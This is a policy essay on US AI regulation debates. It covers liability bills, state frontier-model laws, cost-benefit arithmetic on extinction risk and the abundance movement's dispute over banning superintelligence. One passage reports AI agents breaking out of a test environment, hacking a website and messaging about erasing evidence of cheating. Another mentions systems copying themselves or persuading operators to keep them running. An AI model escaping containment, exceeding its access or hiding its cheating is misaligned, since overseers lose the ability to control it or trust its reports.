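HB 452 took effect in May 2025, and its disclosure section remains in the state code, according to Counsel Stack's *Disclosure requirements* (2026). The Better Utah Institute's *Companion Chatbot Safety Act* reports that Utah's House voted 68–1 in 2026 to regulate companion chatbots as well, but that the bill failed in the Senate. No compliance study like New York's has appeared for HB 452, so its better reputation comes from its design rather than from known results.

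### AlphaFold and the AI LEAD Act

Barkley's main example of a benefit that regulation could have prevented is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. He told Reason that it exists because researchers were "free to release and iterate on imperfect models in the open". He was criticizing the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. The bill includes strict liability, which makes makers legally responsible for harm without proof that they were careless. The article reported his view that this would have discouraged such experiments and left researchers without the tool.

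The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let people who suffer harm sue an AI developer on four grounds: careless design, careless instructions or warnings, a broken promise about the product, and strict liability. For a design claim, the victim would normally also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Strict liability would apply if the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it and the defect caused the harm. The developer would then have to pay even if it "exercised all possible care".

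AlphaFold's history only partly matches Barkley's description. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed it in private. The first version won a 2018 contest to predict unpublished protein structures, and a redesigned AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin. DeepMind released the code and opened a database of predictions in July 2021, but barred commercial use of the trained model until January 2022. In May 2024 it published AlphaFold 3 without the code, which it released for academic use that November after scientists protested.

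Most of the work on imperfect versions therefore took place inside a company. The public archive of protein structures that DeepMind used for training was open, as were the contest and the improved versions that outside scientists built after 2021. If Barkley meant that later work, "in the open" is accurate, but the later work does not explain how AlphaFold came to exist.

A protein predictor such as AlphaFold would certainly count as an AI system under the bill, since the definition includes almost any software that makes predictions, but liability would be much harder to show. A wrong prediction is not automatically an unreasonably dangerous defect. It would reach a patient only after laboratory work and clinical trials, and AlphaFold labels each part of a structure with a confidence score.

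Two other provisions give Barkley a better argument. The bill counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, whereas ordinary product liability usually excludes purely financial losses. A biotech company that wasted $5 million on a mistaken structure could at least try to sue. The bill also voids terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. Open-source developers normally rely on such terms, and the bill makes no exception for free or academic software. Google could afford to defend itself, but a university group that gives its model away might decide not to publish.

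Free research tools are a hard case for strict liability in general because their makers can't raise prices to cover the risk, as a company that sells a chatbot can. If a laboratory gives away a model worth $500 million to other scientists and expects $1 million in legal claims, it would lose that $1 million despite the large benefit to society.

The sponsors' case rests on that second kind of product. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley asked why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not an AI company. If a $2 million safeguard would prevent $10 million of harm to users, a company has a reason to install it if it must pay for that harm, but may skip it otherwise. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in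 Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill does not prescribe how companies must develop their systems.

This is a strong reply to Barkley in particular, because permissionless innovation depends on the law dealing with harms as they appear, and lawsuits are one of the main ways it does so. Under the bill, an American developer would need no licence or audit, and nobody could win damages without proving harm. The bill also draws partly on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a free-market group that promotes a right to compute, according to the law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Barkley's objection is most convincing against strict liability and the bill's breadth, and an exception for free research software would answer much of it.

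The bill has mattered little in practice so far. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists it as still in committee, and Reason itself implied that it was not viable.

### Evidence from Europe and California

Levine's paper makes the opportunity-cost argument clearly but does not estimate the cost of any AI law. Its main evidence is a comparison with the European Union, which he says regulates technology on the precautionary principle. The seven largest American technology companies were worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and venture investment in American start-ups in 2023 was 165% higher. Regulation may explain some of that gap, but so may Europe's smaller capital markets and many languages. Most of these American companies were also already dominant before the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018.

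Rebecca Janssen and colleagues provide better evidence in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store and new app launches fell by half. Because nobody can tell beforehand which apps will succeed, a fall in launches also removes some future hits. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, the economists estimated that the GDPR reduced consumer surplus from apps by about a third in the long run.

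This estimate comes close to measuring the unseen loss that Barkley has in mind. But it omits the privacy that users gained, its long-run figure depends on the model, and other changes in the app market could have contributed to the fall. The GDPR also governs personal data across a continent, so the result provides little evidence about the likely effects of one state's law on therapy chatbots.

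The figures tend to change as advocates repeat them. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, Marar (2026) wrote that a 2022 study had found 33% fewer new apps than expected after the GDPR. If he meant the Play Store study, he mistook the figure for apps that left the store for the fall in new apps, which was larger. He also wrote that California's privacy law "imposed" an estimated $55 billion in compliance costs on between 15,643 and 570,066 businesses. That estimate was a 2019 forecast, made before the law took effect, and the top of its range for affected businesses is 36 times the bottom.

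### The investment boom

Supporters of state regulation reply that AI companies are thriving. The Gulf Today article argued that there is "no serious evidence" that state laws harm innovation, since investment, data-centre construction and company valuations had all risen while states legislated. Reason opposes most of the laws, but its report that venture capital firms put $259 billion into AI companies in 2025 supports this reply. By early summer of that year, state legislators had introduced about 1,000 AI bills, according to MultiState.

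The investment boom makes it very unlikely that state laws have crippled the industry, but it can't rule out a smaller loss, because nobody knows how much companies would have invested without those laws. Most of the bills never became law, so the boom is weak evidence about the effects they would have had. Investment totals also depend heavily on a few giant companies, while compliance costs weigh most on small ones. If a start-up abandoned a tutoring app over a $200,000 legal bill, the effect on a $259 billion total would be too small to notice.

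The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour. Gulf Today noted that large companies often follow the strictest big state's standard nationwide, so 50 sets of rules need not mean 50 versions of a product. Levine calls this the "Sacramento Effect" and objects that it lets California decide what people in smaller states can buy.

Neither side has measured how many products a particular state AI law delayed or stopped, what those products would have been worth, or how much harm the law prevented. In 2025, Illinois and Nevada banned AI therapy while Utah allowed it with conditions. Researchers could start with these laws, which are on Barkley's lists, by comparing how many people in the three states used therapy chatbots, how many went without any care, and how often users came to harm.

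## 2025 to 2026: existential risk and the split in the abundance movement

A rule's hidden downsides are easiest to weigh when the harm it might prevent is limited, as with hiring software or therapy chatbots. Existential risk is much harder to weigh. Direct statements by Barkley on existential risk, slowing AI down or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) are hard to find. Barkley's Montana slides mention none of these subjects, though they cover consumer surplus, health care and wages.

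Any account of his stance on existential risk is therefore an inference. He rejects limits based on hypothetical risks, and human extinction can only be a hypothetical risk before it happens. He also advised Montana legislators not to copy California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, the two state laws aimed most directly at catastrophes from frontier models.

### The frontier laws Barkley rejected

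California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

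The RAISE Act was stricter when Barkley put it on his list. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, noted in its comparison of state bills. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

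Barkley's rejection of SB 53 is the more revealing of the two, because that law mostly requires disclosure. Someone who took extinction risk seriously but distrusted licences could easily support it. The most likely explanation is that Barkley considers the danger too speculative to justify even reporting duties. But his slides give no reason, and he may only have thought that a copy of California's law would add paperwork and very little safety in Montana, which has no frontier laboratories.

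He does accept one safeguard against disaster, human fallback for AI that runs critical infrastructure. He praised Montana's SB 212 for including it, but legislators had already removed it. The mistake was easy to make, because Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the signed act under a title that mentions shutdowns. A fallback would help if the AI controlling a dam failed, but it would do much less against the systems that worry safety advocates, which could copy themselves to other computers or persuade their operators to leave them running.

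### What the Abundance Institute has published

The institute has been more direct. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, one of its papers, accepts that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics make levelheaded arguments, but it blames "fear appeals and threat inflation" for pushing policymakers toward extreme steps to curb or halt progress.

It is fair to criticise exaggeration, but the fact that some people exaggerate a danger does not show that the danger is small. The columnist Matthew Yglesias, himself an abundance advocate, made a similar point in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (Yglesias, 2026), where he asked sceptics to argue with the risk thesis itself instead of dwelling on how eccentric its early believers were.

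Neil Chilson, the institute's head of AI policy and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, has reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known statement of that thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train modern AI rather than programming its goals, so they cannot be sure what goals it will end up with. They argue that a system far more capable than people would pursue its goals even if developers had not intended them, and that humanity would not survive. They want an international halt to the development of such systems.

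Reason's contributor page for Neil Chilson lists the review under the headline "Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You", with a summary that describes the book as "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress". A reader could accept the headline's denial of the danger or the summary's criticism of the remedy without accepting both. The review is evidence only of Chilson's view. He and Barkley are colleagues, but nothing shows whether Barkley agrees.

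### Harm that nobody can undo

Safety advocates reply that trial and error fails when nobody can correct the harm afterwards. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which is critical of this school, summarises its argument that a superintelligent system would respond too quickly and cleverly for people to beat it once a conflict had started, so people have to prevent the conflict.

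Much then depends on whether smaller accidents would give a warning and whether people would act on it. Thompson reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) that OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment that summer and hacked the website Hugging Face. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages, including some about how to erase evidence of cheating. An optimist can point out that the incident came early, did limited damage and left a written record. Andrea Miotti drew the opposite lesson in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

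Barkley's demonstrated-harm rule could cover such a case. An unauthorised hack is a real harm, so on the more charitable reading of "demonstrably", the rule would permit some restrictions on autonomous AI well before a catastrophe.

### A break-even sum

Rough arithmetic shows why safety advocates think even a small risk deserves an expensive response. In the earlier illustration based on Barkley's figure, losing all AI tools for six months would cost Americans about $48 billion. If each of 340 million American lives is worth $10 million, close to the values US agencies use when they judge safety rules, extinction would cost Americans $3.4 quadrillion. A six-month delay would then be worth its cost if it cut the probability of extinction by at least about 0.0014 percentage points, or one chance in 71,000.

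The quadrillion-dollar total is equivalent to paying $141 per person for a 1-in-71,000 reduction in the risk of death, and people make trades of roughly that size when they buy safer cars. The total looks absurd because it is more than 100 times the annual output of the United States. Counting people abroad and people not yet born, whom the total leaves out, would lower the break-even further.

Critics have good answers. Nobody has data on how often advanced AI destroys civilisations, so any estimate of how much a particular rule reduces that risk is partly invented. The stakes are also so large that nearly any rule would pass a cost-benefit test. A rule that costs $1 billion needs to cut the risk by only one chance in 3.4 million, and a legislator could use the same reasoning to defend two contradictory rules.

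A rule may also fail to reduce the risk, or may increase it by giving less careful developers the lead. Suppose a delay has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.002 points, just enough to justify the cost. If the chances are 55% and 45%, the expected reduction is 0.001 points, which is too small to justify the cost.

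Delay can also cause deaths. About three million Americans die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths and the rule postpones that by six months, about 150,000 more people die. At $10 million each, those deaths add $1.5 trillion to the cost and raise the break-even to about 0.046 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% would still accept the delay if it removed a hundredth of that risk, but someone who puts it at 0.1% would need the delay to remove almost half.

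These answers are strong arguments against a general pause, but they are a much weaker defense of Barkley's opposition to SB 53, which hardly delays anything. Its reporting duties cost a small fraction of $48 billion, and they could give regulators some of the evidence Barkley wants them to have before they act.

### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

In 2026, some of the people building frontier models asked for restraint. On July 27, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful models. The next day, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI starts to advance beyond human control. Thompson listed Amodei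 and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories, and noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also expressed support for slowing down.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over what he called a race to self-improving superintelligence. The fear is that AI will learn to build successively better AI faster than people can check the results. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed. By December 1, Amodei had proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. Safety experts objected that it would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

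Free-market writers have long suspected that established companies welcome regulation because it burdens their rivals. Amodei's proposals on China fit that suspicion, since they would hinder Anthropic's competitors, but Coxon's resignation doesn't, and a general slowdown would restrain Anthropic too. Thompson was more struck that most people who sign such letters go straight back to building more powerful AI.

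That gap may reflect insincerity. It may also exist because a company that stops alone loses ground to the others, which would explain why the petition asked for international tools. Barkley's preference for letting the market lead does not solve that problem. He could still reply that people who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects, and that their alarm, even if sincere, is not a demonstrated harm.

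Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan had taken a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compared AI to electricity and the internet.

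Barkley could accept most of that diagnosis, but he would like the three researchers' recommendations less, because they want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means preparing for harms before they occur, and some of that preparation, such as stronger public health systems and better protection for power grids, is work for governments.

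### Abundance with an active government

Narayanan put the case to Ezra Klein in the Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Klein and Derek Thompson wrote *Abundance* (2025), the movement's best-known book. They argue that American liberals became better at stopping projects than at completing them. Zoning keeps housing scarce, environmental reviews delay clean energy, and public projects such as California's high-speed railway accumulate so many requirements that they barely get built.

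Barkley would probably agree with much of this. But Klein and Thompson want to remove obstacles partly so that government can do more. They admire Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the federal government paid for Covid vaccine development and ordered doses in advance, and they want more public money for risky science. If permits were delaying a power line, both camps would simplify the permits, but Klein and Thompson would also consider having the government build the line.

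Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson are also optimistic about technology. In a hostile post, *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025), the Revolving Door Project pointed out that their book *Abundance* opens with a utopian science-fiction scene in which AI has shortened the working week and society shares the profits because AI was built from humanity's collective knowledge. The Abundance Institute's free-market version of abundance includes no comparable sharing of profits.

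Weigel (2025), in *The A-word*, described the abundance coalition as made up of "yes-in-my-backyard liberals and deregulatory libertarians". Barkley belongs with the libertarians, judging by his career and policy principles. The two groups can work together on housing without agreeing about how large government should be, but AI makes that disagreement harder to avoid.

### Whether AI resembles housing

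Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, is among those who apply the movement's ideas to AI rules. The analogy is between an AI audit or impact assessment and the environmental review of an apartment block. Each requirement looks reasonable, but together they add months of delay and give opponents many chances to object, so small builders give up. A state that followed this reasoning would count the total burden of its rules and drop those that achieve little.

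The analogy to housing works well for paperwork like that created by New York City's hiring law. It works less well for the AI industry as a whole, and one of the best objections comes from inside the abundance movement. Jerusalem Demsas, an abundance liberal who edits the magazine The Argument, wrote in a passage quoted by the Revolving Door Project that developers have little trouble building data centres and don't need a counterpart to the pro-housing movement. Housing advocates can point to a shortage, while AI has been getting cheaper and more widely used without such a movement.

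Demsas was answering The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, in which Dylan Gyauch-Lewis argued that abundance liberals are too close to the AI industry. One example was Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman who had registered as a lobbyist for OpenAI and Oracle before launching a centrist group aligned with the abundance agenda. Such ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they can't show that it is wrong. They also have little bearing on Barkley, whose institute promoted AI openly from the start.

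The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a more substantive objection in *Too Big to Fail*. It argues that leading companies chose the most capital- and resource-intensive way of building AI, and that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, matched leading American ones with far less infrastructure. If that is right, building more data centres does not necessarily create more abundance, and a policy that clears the way for the largest projects may subsidise an inefficient approach. But DeepSeek also supports Barkley's case, because a competitor found the cheaper method without any rule requiring it.

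### The argument over banning superintelligence

The movement's disagreement about AI became public in September 2026. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (Pethokoukis, 2026), James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence. He attributed them to an aversion on both left and right to the risk and disruption of market capitalism. He had written in August, in *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis, 2026), that he favoured continued AI progress and had long doubted that government would do much to delay it.

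It is unclear whose call within the movement provoked Pethokoukis. The most prominent demand for a permanent ban came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced a bill on September 3. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Neither sponsor is known as an abundance advocate, so the title of Pethokoukis's article presumably refers to someone else. Thompson and Yglesias had both published essays on AI risk in the preceding two weeks, but Yglesias said he wanted to prevent "a reckless sprint" to self-improving AI, which is a narrower goal than a permanent ban.

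Before the bill, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, had called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Sanders–Casar bill would make the prohibition permanent, and even some people who want strict regulation objected to that. Gary Marcus, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), supported a federal AI agency and thought that a pause of several years might be necessary, but opposed a permanent ban by one country. According to a summary he reproduced, the bill's maximum penalty is 20 years in prison.

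Free-market critics focused on what the bill would cover. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to an earlier article by Miotti, objected that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." The second objection is weak, since many countries banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a human. The objections also contradict each other, because one critic thinks the AI to be banned already exists and the other thinks it is imaginary. Both suggest that the definition is the hardest part of any such law. A ban on systems that match human thinking could cover useful products, while a ban on systems that escape human control might take effect too late.

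Barkley would almost certainly oppose the bill, since it would prohibit a technology before it had harmed anyone. But the right to compute that he helped promote could not stop a valid federal ban, because Montana's act restrains only the state and local governments, and federal law would override it.
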